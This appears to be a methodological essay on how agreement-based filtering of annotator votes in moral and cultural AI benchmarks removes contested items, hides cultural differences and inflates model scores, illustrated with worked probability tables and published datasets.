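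Another way to tell labeling mistakes from real disagreement is to check whether the labels differ in a consistent direction. In one of the four datasets, three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labeled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. If these had been mistakes, the immigrants would sometimes have been the ones who saw no hate speech.

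Harvey and colleagues found in 2026 that annotation teams still often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality. They object that agreement is evidence of reliability (another round would give similar labels), not of validity (the labels capture what the builder wanted to measure). Annotators who share a flawed assumption will agree with one another.

### Faults that agreement left in ETHICS

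Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, audited the moral benchmark ETHICS in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* They relabeled 100 random items from each of the three categories named after moral theories: deontology (duties), utilitarianism (pleasantness) and virtue ethics (character traits). The items had already passed the agreement rules that Hendrycks and colleagues set for each category.

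Each item in the utilitarianism category is a pair of scenarios, the first of which is supposed to be more pleasant. The philosophers' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 19% of these pairs. The philosophers judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context to be answered correctly. Another 18% of the deontology items tested no ethical reasoning, because a reader could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible. An invented example is a person who declines to walk a dog because the dog is on the moon.

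The audit establishes some of these faults more firmly than others. A careful reader can check whether an item lacks a needed fact or depends on a physical impossibility. The 19% is harder to interpret. The philosophers regard their labels as more expert, but training in ethics gives nobody special authority on which of two afternoons is more pleasant, so some of those pairs may simply be disagreements. The audit also doesn't report how often its two authors agreed with each other. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone could move the 19% by about eight points either way.

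Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that utilitarianism is not only about pleasantness. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, is one form of it. Even if seven workers agreed on which scenario is more pleasant, the item would still be a poor test of whether a model understands utilitarianism.

### A case where people really do disagree

The clearest evidence of moral disagreement among validators comes from a study with another purpose. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether models treat people differently according to race and gender. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas from an existing set called DailyDilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students, and must choose between staying silent and reporting it. Three annotators independently answered several questions about each dilemma:

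| Question | Agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option should the person take, going by the story alone? | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 |
| Which option, after reading a bad consequence of each? | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates. With two options, a unanimous dilemma contains three agreeing pairs of annotators and a 2–1 split contains one. The three pairs agreed on 65, 65 and 68 of the 100 dilemmas, a total of 198 agreements, which means 49 dilemmas were unanimous. A filter that required unanimity would delete the other 51.

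Carelessness can't easily explain those 51. The same people, reading the same stories, split on only six dilemmas when asked who benefits, which takes a dissenting vote in 2% of cases. People may slip more often on harder questions, but they would have to slip many times more often to produce 51 splits. Missing facts about consequences don't explain much either, since supplying them added only three unanimous dilemmas. That comparison is slightly weaker than it seems, because the spreadsheet displayed the consequences from the start and the researchers relied on the annotators not to read ahead. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas, and the pattern supports them. Three annotators are too few to show how the wider public would divide, and DailyDilemmas is a collection of hard cases, so the rate is weak evidence about simpler items.

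### What ScopeBench's votes suggest about its deleted norms

Readers of ScopeBench can only infer the reasons for the votes from the votes themselves. Liang and colleagues released the full votes for the 3,323 norms they kept, but none for the 1,022 they deleted. Of the kept norms, 85 passed by two votes to one.

Suppose that the deleted norms were mostly cases on which people are evenly divided, so that each validator was as likely to reject the label as to confirm it. Three such votes behave like three coin tosses:

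| Votes confirming the label | Share of evenly divided norms | Expected number, if all 85 norms at 2–1 were evenly divided | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 28 | 3,238 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 85 | 85 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 85 | 1,022 together with the row below |
| 0 | 1/8 | 28 | see above |

Evenly divided norms should lose by one vote to two about as often as they win by two to one. If all 85 norms that won by two to one were evenly divided, such norms would account for about 113 deletions, or 11% of the total, including unanimous rejections. The true figure could be much lower, because validators' mistakes alone might explain the 85. If validators wrongly rejected a correct label once in a hundred votes, 3,323 correctly labeled norms would produce about 98 splits of two to one.

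So most of the deleted norms were probably clear rejections, which is plausible because each candidate label was a guess from the norm's source. Clear rejections need not be unanimous. If all the deleted norms were alike, the vote counts would imply that a validator confirmed the label at most about 18% of the time, and roughly two in five of the norms would still have had one vote in favor.

The other possibility is that the three votes were not independent. Validators who have similar training and read the same label and source may vote alike, even on a norm that would divide a larger group. The blind check on 100 kept norms gives some support to this. Three people who agreed as often as its two annotators did would be unanimous on about 83–84% of norms. The original validators, who saw the label and source, were unanimous on about 96% of an equal mix of universal and specific norms.

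Liang and colleagues instead read the deletions as norms with "genuine scope ambiguity" that three people could not settle. But three validators choosing between "agree" and "disagree" always produce a majority, and every deleted norm had at least two votes against its label. A norm can still be ambiguous if neither label fits it. A validator who thinks a hospitality custom belongs to a dozen countries, rather than to one country or to everybody, can only accept or reject the label "specific". In the released record, the team encodes a rejection as a vote for the opposite label, which this validator would also consider wrong. The validators' written justifications could separate wrong labels from norms that fit neither label, so for the deleted norms they would be more useful than the vote counts.

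## How voting rules shift a dataset toward consensus, worked in numbers

When the votes on a benchmark's deleted items are unavailable, we can still estimate which items a filter rule removes by making an assumption about how good the candidate labels were. We can also estimate how many of the removed items are *contested items*, meaning they divide the wider population and not only the few validators.

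### The odds for a single item

Let *p* be the share of a population that accepts an item's candidate label. If half the population thinks Maya was wrong to refuse her brother the loan, the label "wrong" has *p* = 0.5. Suppose a builder draws validators at random from that population and they vote independently. Each validator accepts the label with probability *p*, and all *n* accept it with probability *p*ⁿ. A 2-of-3 rule allows one rejection, which can come from any of the three validators, so the item passes with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For a 4-of-5 rule, the probability is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

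| Share of people who accept the label | Passes 2 of 3 | Passes 4 of 5 | Passes 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 13% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

An item whose label half of people accept passes the 2-of-3 rule half the time and the 3-of-3 rule one time in eight. The 3-of-3 rule also rejects more than a quarter of the items whose label nine in ten people accept.

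### The odds for a whole dataset

The effect on a dataset depends on how p varies across its items. The usual tool for describing this is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two settings, a and b. Raising a moves items toward 1, raising b moves them toward 0, and the average is a/(a + b). The height of the curve at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

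A unanimity rule keeps each item with probability pⁿ, so the curve for the kept items is the old curve multiplied by pⁿ:

p^(a+n−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

If the candidates' acceptance rates follow Beta(a, b), those of the items that n validators accept unanimously follow Beta(a + n, b). Each additional validator shifts this distribution further toward full acceptance.

Suppose a generator is usually right, and the share of people who accept each of its labels, p, follows Beta(4, 1), which has a mean of 80%. An item is contested if between 30% and 70% of people accept its label. When b is 1, the share of items with p below any value x is xᵃ, so the contested share is 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 23%. Among items that three voters all accept, it is 0.7⁷ − 0.3⁷, or 8%. The table compares this generator with a much worse one, for which p is uniform, so a label is as likely to have 5% support as 50% or 95%.

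| Rule | Usually right, Beta(4, 1): items kept | Contested share of kept items | Uniform: items kept | Contested share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 23% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 of 3 | 86% | 16% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 72% | 10% | 33% | 26% |
| 3 of 3 | 57% | 8% | 25% | 23% |

With the good generator, every rule moves the dataset toward consensus, and the strict rules move it a long way. The limits of 30% and 70% are arbitrary, but the drift is larger with narrower ones. Items that 40% to 60% of people accept make up 10% of the candidates but only 3% of the items kept when three votes must be unanimous.

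In the uniform case, by contrast, the 2-of-3 rule deletes half of the items but leaves the contested share at exactly 40%. Out of 1,000 candidates, it deletes 277 whose label more than 70% of people reject, 200 contested items, and 23 whose label more than 70% accept. The dataset loses 200 of its 400 contested items, but the rest of it shrinks at the same rate. The rule mainly removes wrong labels, as its designers intended.

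With the good generator, only 8 of 1,000 candidates have a clearly wrong label, meaning one that more than 70% of people reject. The 2-of-3 rule deletes 143 items, including 7 with clearly wrong labels and 92 that are contested. The 3-of-3 rule deletes 429, of which 8 have clearly wrong labels, 185 are contested, and 236 have labels that more than 70% of people accept. As generators improve, a larger share of the items deleted by a fixed voting rule are therefore contested or drew unlucky votes. A builder who moves to a better model and keeps the old rule gets cleaner labels and a stronger drift toward consensus.

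### What a small panel can't establish

The contested items that survive are a separate problem, because they carry a single gold label like all the others. In the example with the good generator, the 2-of-3 rule keeps 140 contested items among 857, and the 3-of-3 rule keeps 47 among 571. All three voters accepted each of those 47, so nothing in the data distinguishes an item that everybody accepts from one that divides people evenly but happened to draw three voters who accept it.

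The Beta curve can also be used to estimate how likely another person is to reject a label after a vote. Before any votes, a person picked at random has an 80% chance of accepting one of the good generator's labels. After three acceptances, the distribution is Beta(7, 1), with an average of 7/8, so one more person would still reject the label one time in eight. After a two-to-one vote in favor, that chance is one in four.

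For the same reason, validators' agreement on the kept items is a poor guide to how much people generally agree. Under a unanimity rule it is always 100%, because any item that a validator rejects is dropped. Two new people would give the same verdict on 81% of the good generator's kept items, and on 73% of all its candidates. The gap is smaller under the 2-of-3 rule, where the original validators agree 78% of the time on kept items and new ones would agree 76% of the time. A builder who wants to publish an agreement figure should compute it before filtering, or have new people label the kept items.

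*PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic graders of AI agents, has a related result with real annotators. Three people judged 150 pairs and noted how sure they were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Publishing only the first figure would mean reporting about twice the agreement found on the remaining pairs.

### Comparing the arithmetic with real votes

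The derivation assumes independent votes and a smooth spread of p, and two of the datasets already described fit it badly, in opposite ways.

For the good generator, the arithmetic predicts that two thirds of the items kept by a 2-of-3 rule will have all three votes, but in ScopeBench 97.4% do. A Beta distribution can reproduce ScopeBench's counts only with extreme settings, a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.02. Nearly every norm would then have a label that almost everybody accepts or almost everybody rejects, and only about 2% of the candidates would be contested. The alternative is that the three validators didn't vote independently. If they always voted alike, they would count as one validator, and a 3-of-3 rule would keep 80% of the good generator's items. All of the kept items would look unanimous, though 17% of them would be contested.

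The Schwartz-value texts of Chetvergov and colleagues show the reverse. Their annotators chose the models' label in 78% of all votes. If every text had exactly the same 78% chance, with no difference between easy and hard texts, the two votes would fall like this:

| Votes for the models' label | Expected if all texts were alike | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 609 | 611 |
| One | 343 | 339 |
| Neither | 48 | 50 |

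The match is very close. One annotator's vote gave almost no information about the other's, so requiring both votes deleted 389 texts nearly at random. That may be why such a large cut changed the average score so little. The texts did differ, since models did worse on those with fewer votes, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out moderate differences. But a filter can shift a dataset toward consensus only if the items differ in consensus and the votes reflect that difference.

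A third dataset can be compared before and after filtering. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models assign responsibility and blame as people do. Two experts in social psychology independently chose one of four levels for each of 8,800 questions, without seeing any proposed label, and the benchmark keeps only the 7,639 on which they agreed. This filter removed 11% of the questions about scenarios the researchers built from templates and 17% of those about real conflicts from Reddit. Among the template questions, it removed 9% of those about people with no special duty toward each other and 15% of those in which one person may share the blame for another's conduct, such as a parent for a child.

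The largest change is in the answers. These are the blame questions for the built scenarios:

| Blame | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 583 | 556 | 5% |
| Medium | 733 | 550 | 25% |
| Low | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| None | 612 | 592 | 3% |

The filter removed a quarter of the "medium" cases and almost none of the cases at either end. This is partly mechanical, because a "medium" judgment can shift to a label on either side, while "high" and "none" can shift in only one direction. The exact percentages also depend on whose label the researchers counted in the "before" column when experts disagreed. Even so, the remaining test has a larger share of people who are plainly guilty or plainly innocent, and a smaller share who are partly to blame. The paper says that the set's broad composition hardly changed, which is true of the scenario types, but it acknowledges that the label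 frequencies did change.

### Validators who can see the label

In many projects, validators see the candidate label before they vote, and people tend to stay close to a proposed answer, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose each validator has a 30% chance of accepting the label automatically and otherwise judges the item normally. The chance of acceptance then rises from p to 0.3 + 0.7p. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a label that nine people in ten would otherwise reject passes 31% of the time instead of 3%, and an evenly divided item passes 72% of the time instead of 50%. With the good generator and a 3-of-3 rule, the retention rate rises from 57% to 67%, and the contested share of the kept items rises from 8% to 12%.

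Anchoring therefore weakens the drift toward consensus, but it does so by letting through items with the generator's answer attached, including some answers that most people would have called wrong. Higher retention and agreement make the dataset look better.

The best evidence on the size of the effect in subjective tasks comes from Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They gave 410 crowdworkers excerpts from community conversations and asked them to tag the themes in each. The main set had 200 excerpts, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and five people tagged each one. Some workers saw tags suggested by GPT-4 and others did not. Suppose a builder had used these workers to filter GPT-4's tags:

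| Workers who must also choose the tag | GPT-4 tags kept, workers saw no suggestions | GPT-4 tags kept, workers saw them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, one of which identified them as AI-generated. The same model's labels look mostly wrong or mostly right depending on whether people saw them before labeling. Some of the increase could be a real improvement, since suggestions can help readers notice themes they missed. Choosing from 20 possible tags is also harder than a yes-or-no vote, so the effect on a question like Maya's may be smaller.

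Something similar happened in a dataset about values. Yao and colleagues had three annotators label 200 chatbot replies from scratch and later revise GPT-4's labels. The annotators agreed with one another much more when revising. The team took this as confirmation that GPT-4's labels were valid, but people who start from the same draft will agree more whether the draft is good or bad. The annotators did say that many of GPT-4's labels were reasonable.

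In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept wrong suggestions by asking 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Workers caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules to notice. Errors in moral labels resemble the last group more than the first, because there is no typo to spot. Workers who distrusted AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, so the result of a check depends partly on who does it.

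The same experiment tested what happens when rejecting takes more work than accepting. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. ScopeBench avoided this bias because its validators had to justify a vote in either direction. A project that asks validators to write a replacement for every item they reject creates the same bias.

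Not every study finds strong anchoring. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's emotion labels on 40 Polish texts, then label without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly from its earlier 70% to 80%, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. Two people and 40 texts are too few to show much, but the extra time is a good reason for builders to show labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of the labels a model suggested. Builders can also get both an independent vote and a comparison with the model by revealing its label only after the annotator has chosen one, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did.

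### Filters on top of filters

Each round of unanimous voting shifts the dataset further toward consensus. If the candidates are uniformly distributed, requiring three unanimous votes changes their distribution to Beta(4, 1), the one used above for a good generator. Requiring three more, perhaps by a second team that reuses the items, changes it to Beta(7, 1). The contested share falls from 40% to 23% to 8%. The second team would see a retention rate of 57% and might not know that the first had already deleted three quarters of the original items.

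Datasets are often filtered before anyone votes. ETHICS, for example, avoided divisive topics, and Liang and colleagues collected norms meant to fall clearly on one side of the universal/specific divide. In the blame benchmark, the researchers chose Reddit posts with a clear bad outcome, had one model rewrite them and strip out harmful or biased content, and had a second model discard the flawed ones. The experts voted last, so the 17% they removed from the Reddit questions is a share of what remained after those steps.

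Such early choices can make a later filter look less strict. The good generator produces 232 contested items in 1,000. If the builder drops half of them in advance by avoiding sensitive subjects, the 3-of-3 rule keeps 548 of the remaining 884 candidates. The retention rate rises from 57% to 62%, while the contested share of the finished set falls from 8% to 4%. A high retention rate can mean that the items were good or that somebody removed the difficult ones earlier.

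Model checks don't always push toward consensus. In *PADMÉ*, filtering by two model judges raised agreement on labels, but human annotators were not significantly more confident about the pairs that either judge kept. Filters that remove the items models find easy can shift a dataset away from consensus. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined one such filter, AFLite, on two datasets. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less human annotators agreed on the remaining items. Those items could be hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the study's results don't show which. A human vote after such a filter would delete many of the items it selected, so a builder who wants to keep the hard ones would first have to separate them from the ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

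## Norms that differ between cultures and who the validators are

The arithmetic so far assumes a single population from which validators are drawn at random. In practice, builders hire whoever is available on a paid-work platform, or people from one or two countries. The group they hire from is the *validator pool*, and its makeup affects which cultural differences a benchmark keeps, hides or deletes.

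### One norm in two groups

Take an invented item about a man who moves his elderly mother into a care home although he has a spare room. The generator labels this "wrong". In group A, 95% of people accept the label, and in group B only 30% do. The item's chance of survival depends on where the validators come from:

| Validators | Kept if all 3 must agree | Kept if 2 of 3 must agree |
|---|---|---|
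| All from A | 86% | 99% |
| Drawn from a pool that is nine tenths A | 69% | 96% |
| Drawn from an evenly mixed pool | 24% | 68% |
| All from B | 3% | 22% |

Under the strict rule, three validators from A keep the item 86% of the time (0.95³), with a gold label that is wrong for most of group B. Their votes are unanimous, so the difference between the groups doesn't show in them. In the mixed pool, average acceptance is 62.5%, so the strict rule usually deletes the item that would have shown the difference, keeping it 24% of the time (0.625³). Under the 2-of-3 rule, even the mixed pool keeps the item about two-thirds of the time, with A's answer as the gold label.

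If the generator had labeled the same act "not wrong", validators from B would have kept the item 34% of the time and validators from A almost never. Two builders could apply the same rule to the same scenario, publish opposite gold labels, and each report unanimous votes.

Votes from the mixed pool also don't distinguish a cultural difference from ordinary disagreement. A label that 62.5% of people in each group accepted would also pass 24% of the time. A builder can separate these cases only by recording each validator's group and collecting enough votes from both groups.

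Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are like the care-home item, and that 95% of people in each group accept the labels of the other 900. Under the strict rule, validators from A keep 857 items, of which 86 have a label that most of B rejects. A model that always gave the majority answer in B could score at most 90% on this test. A mixed pool keeps 796 items, and only 24 have such a label. The mixed pool is better for people in B, but it leaves few questions on which the two groups differ.

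### The Indian relabeling of ETHICS

ETHICS comes close to having all its validators from one culture, since its workers all came from three Western countries. For the items about pleasantness, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank scenarios as a typical American would. To estimate the influence of culture, they had ten workers in India relabel each short everyday scenario in the test set and took the majority verdict, breaking ties at random. The majority verdict matched the benchmark's label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that misread idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches and that culture caused a small fraction.

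The relabeling can detect one type of problem, in which an item survives the filter because Western workers agree on a verdict that most Indians reject. The 93.9% agreement suggests that such items are uncommon among the short scenarios.

The Indian workers' judgments can't show how much cultural variation the builders removed, because the workers never saw the disputed scenarios the builders had deleted or the divisive topics they had avoided. They also judged only situations that Western workers had thought to write about. Touching a book with one's foot, which many people in India consider disrespectful, would probably not occur to a worker in Ohio as a moral question.

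A majority vote among ten workers can also hide a lot of individual disagreement. If three in ten Indian workers rejected the label on every scenario, the majority verdict would still match the label about 90% of the time. If a quarter rejected it, the match would be 95%. The published figure could therefore reflect anything from a few badly mismatched items to a sizable minority who dissent on every item. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no figure for ten new American workers, who would have misread some scenarios too, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of culture.

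### Local forms of shared values

Choosing validators who know a culture well doesn't settle every question about its norms. The hospitality customs, family rules and religious food rules that ScopeBench dropped show why, because each is a local form of a widely held value.

Suppose that custom in one place requires a host to offer food three times before accepting a guest's refusal. The three offers are local, but people nearly everywhere think that a host should feed a guest. A validator who thinks of the three offers will confirm the label "specific", while one who thinks of the duty to feed guests will reject it, even if both know the custom well. To decide whether a norm is specific to a place, a validator also has to know what people do in other places, and growing up with the norm doesn't teach that.

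Liang and colleagues also removed "specific" norms that substantially overlapped with "universal" ones, which targets the same kind of case. In the finished benchmark, all 2,094 norms classed as customs, religious rules or etiquette are labeled "specific", while most social and legal norms are labeled "universal". A model could score 92% by recognizing only each norm's category and giving the more common label for that category. Hospitality customs that express a universal duty might have been exceptions to this pattern.

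The team acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases in the universal/specific divide. The deleted items fall among these cases, where cultures share a value but differ over how to honor it.

### What in-country validation fixes

Local validators prevent the most obvious error, in which outsiders approve a label that most local people would reject. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that machine-written norms need this check. Gemini 2.0 Pro watched 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows, named a social norm in each, and stated whether a character followed or broke it. Three annotators with long experience of the relevant culture then checked every entry and changed 18–26% of the fields for the American shows and 42–53% for the Chinese ones. An American team would presumably have missed many of the errors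 in the Chinese entries.

Even if all three validators come from the country in question, they are a small sample of its people. Suppose that a fifth of the population follows a custom and the rest would deny that it is a norm there. If validators are chosen at random and two of the three must accept an item, the custom has about a 10% chance of being kept, and about half of all panels include nobody who follows it. A norm that four fifths of the country accept has about a 90% chance of being recorded as the country's norm, with no indication that a fifth of the people reject it.

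The wording of the answer options can reduce this effect. Qiu and colleagues remove a norm only after two "Incorrect" votes, so the custom would survive 65% of the time if half of the people who don't keep it answered "Unsure". The rule protects minority practices that other people have never heard of, but not those they deny.

Qiu and colleagues required annotators to have native command of their country's dominant language and checked that their surnames were common in the culture, to screen out people who falsely claimed to belong to it. In countries with many ethnic groups, such as Nigeria or India, these checks are likely to also exclude real members of minorities. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) lists their benchmark among many that treat a few annotators as representative of a culture, and argues that this removes variation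 by class, gender, generation and religion.

Research within single countries supports the objection. *Common to Whom?* (2026) collected everyday cultural knowledge from several regions of India and concludes that such knowledge is regional, not national. It adds that practices may also vary with religion, caste, gender and urban or rural life. One remedy is to label each norm with the group that holds it, so that validators don't have to decide whether the whole country does. *CURE* (2025) did this with about 150,000 existing statements about culture. Only 10,625 (7%) mentioned a region within a country, an ethnic group or a religion, so benchmark builders have few such norms to start from.

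In-country validators may also agree less than outsiders do. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because familiarity makes a norm seem more negotiable. If that holds generally, an agreement filter will delete more items when the validators know the culture, and outsiders' more uniform votes will look like better data. ScopeBench shows the opposite pattern, with more unanimous votes on specific norms than on universal ones. But its validators saw the proposed label and judged how widely a norm applies, rather than whether someone's behavior is acceptable.

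### One rule, uneven cuts

A filter can also treat two cultures differently although the builders apply the same rule to both. These are the results for the television clips, after the annotators had made their corrections:

| | American items | Chinese items |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 511 | 500 |
| All three annotators agreed | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| Two agreed | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| All three differed | 8.2% | 40.8% |

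Requiring unanimity would have kept about 276 American items and 71 Chinese ones, so a benchmark that began balanced would have become four fifths American. Varimalla and colleagues avoided this by sending each item with a two-to-one split to two more annotators and keeping the item if four of the five agreed. Their finished benchmark has 273 American and 269 Chinese items. Retention rates are almost equal, at 53% and 54%, but about 200 of the Chinese items needed the second round of votes.

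Chinese agreement was probably low because the generator's Chinese drafts were worse and each annotator repaired them differently. Greater disagreement among Chinese viewers about right and wrong is a less likely explanation. When annotators agreed on which norm applied, their agreement on whether the character had followed it was about as high for the Chinese shows (kappa 0.59–0.73) as for the American ones (0.59–0.76). A generator that writes poorly about one culture can thus lower agreement among that culture's validators, and a strict rule then removes more of that culture's items from the test.

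### Who disagrees with the majority

Whether a more varied pool of validators would change the votes depends on how much groups differ. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen and colleagues collected about 31,000 judgments from 613 people, making an effort to recruit from marginalized groups. The annotators marked whether they personally agreed with values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 100 situations, 683 in all. On average, they agreed with an item 81% of the time. The team found no significant differences by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education after correcting for the number of tests.

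This is decent evidence that GPT-4's lists don't favor one of these groups overall. It is weaker evidence that the groups judge alike, because the tests compared each group's average over many items, and a group that agrees more on some items and less on others can have the same average as the rest. For example, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that the duty to protect life is relevant to feeding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. Similarly, 8 of 9 conservatives but only 4 of 16 liberals agreed that personal responsibility counts against giving people things for free. These are the most extreme of 683 items, and with so few people in each group, one or two gaps this large could arise by chance. Nationality was not among the eight categories, so the study can't show whether judgments differ between countries.

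The same study shows how much the wording of the question matters. In the quality check with the 91% approval rate, crowdworkers judged whether a value was relevant and well explained, not whether they shared it. If the check had instead required three people from the varied group to agree personally, about half of the items might have survived (0.81³ is 53%, and the share would be higher if some items were much more popular than others). Asking whether a reasonable person could hold a view lets validators with different opinions keep the same item. The varied group also reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, while the crowdworkers, asked to fill in anything missing, made a suggestion 0.35% of the time.

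Country matters in judgments of harmful content. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate datasets and found only 8 that recorded both the demographics and the geographic background of the people who rated content as safe or unsafe. They sorted raters into cultural zones, groups of countries with similar answers in a long-running international survey of values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They estimate that annotation that ignores culture would label as safe about 10% of items that are unsafe by the standards of some cultural group.

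The average effect was small, however. Cultural zone and demographics each accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters, so most of the variation lies between individuals who share a background. A small average effect is compatible with the 10% estimate if the cultural differences are concentrated in certain items, which are the ones a mixed pool under a strict rule would delete.

In *ModelCitizens* (2025), members of a targeted group and people outside it rated the same content for toxicity. The outsiders missed some harm that members saw, and saw harm in content that members considered benign. The two sides disagreed most often about content concerning Black and LGBTQ+ people. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about a US election, found mostly small demographic differences in labeling. The largest was between people of different political ideology over which posts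 were speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Builders often can't check for such effects, because more than half of the hate-speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) don't report who the annotators were.

Individual differences can be systematic even when they don't follow group lines. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Adding a component that learned each annotator's habits to a classifier trained on the text alone raised the average score for predicting an individual's labels from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. If the annotators had differed only through carelessness, the component would have had nothing to learn, although it may have learned how strict each annotator was in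 general as well as their moral outlook.

The annotators agreed least about loyalty, authority and purity, partly because those labels were rarer, which lowers the agreement statistic. Still, many of the norms that ScopeBench dropped concerned respect within the family or religious food rules, which involve similar values. The gain from modeling individuals was largest for purity, at 16.6 points, and smallest for fairness, at 5.2.

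## Why scores rise on the items that remain

When people disagree about an item, no single answer can match all their judgments, so dropping such items raises scores even if the models stay the same. Filtering also raises scores by removing wrong labels, which make good models lose points. The items people agree on are often easier for models too.

### The best score a single answer can reach

Suppose 70% of people think Maya was wrong to refuse her brother the loan. A model that answers "wrong" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and a model that answers "not wrong" agrees 30% of the time. On any item with consensus level *c*, a model that has to pick one answer can match a random person with probability at most *c*.

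A benchmark, though, scores the model against a gold label set by a few validators. If that label is the majority vote of three randomly chosen validators, it matches the view of most people with probability 3*c*² − 2*c*³. A model that always gives the answer most people would give still loses points whenever at least two of the three validators hold the minority view.

| Consensus level | Majority view matches one random person | Majority view matches a label set by 3 validators | Two random people agree with each other |
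|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 82% |

The table shows that a model that always gives the majority view agrees with more people than a typical person does. The agreement between two annotators is therefore not the upper limit for a model, although some researchers treat it as one. In ScopeBench, Liang and colleagues found that the best of 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, matched the gold label on 98.1% of the norms. The annotators who labeled 100 of these norms without seeing the proposed labels matched it 94% of the time, although chance could explain much of the difference in so small a sample.

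The ceiling for a whole test is the average over its items. Take again the generator whose labels 80% of people accept on average, and an imaginary model that always gives the majority view:

| Rule | Items kept | Model matches one random person | Model matches the candidate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 81% | 94% |
| 2 of 3 | 86% | 84% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 57% | 88% | 99% |

The model is the same in every row. Its agreement with the candidate label rises because the filter removes most of the 6% of items whose original label contradicts the majority view, which improves the test. Its agreement with a random person rises mainly because fewer contested items remain, so the test is easier.

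Annotators were unanimous on 49 of the 100 dilemmas that Shafiei and colleagues adapted. A model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen annotator 83% of the time on the full set (49 + 51 × ⅔) and 100% of the time on the 49 unanimous ones.

### Scores sorted by how much people agree

Measured scores follow the same pattern when researchers sort items by agreement. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had professional scriptwriters write conversations about everyday matters, such as choosing a car or fixing a printer. Several models then wrote their own version of each next turn. Five people compared each version with the scriptwriter's for content and style, and also marked whether it was a reasonable way to continue. Finally, a model judge rated the same turns, and the team measured how often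 it matched the rating that most of the five people had chosen:

| Agreement among the five people | Judge answering yes or no | Judge using a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the winning rating | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four gave it | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five gave it | 0.93 | 0.63 |

These ratings concern the quality of chat replies and have no moral content. Subasic and colleagues don't specify which of the three ratings the comparison covers. It probably isn't reasonableness, which has only two options. When five people choose between two options, one always gets at least three votes, so the row for two matching votes would be almost empty.

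All five people agreed on about a quarter of the replies. The yes-or-no judge must therefore have matched people on 80–83% of all replies, depending on how the rest divide between the other two rows. The same judge would score 93%, or 10 to 13 points higher, on a test that kept only the unanimous quarter.

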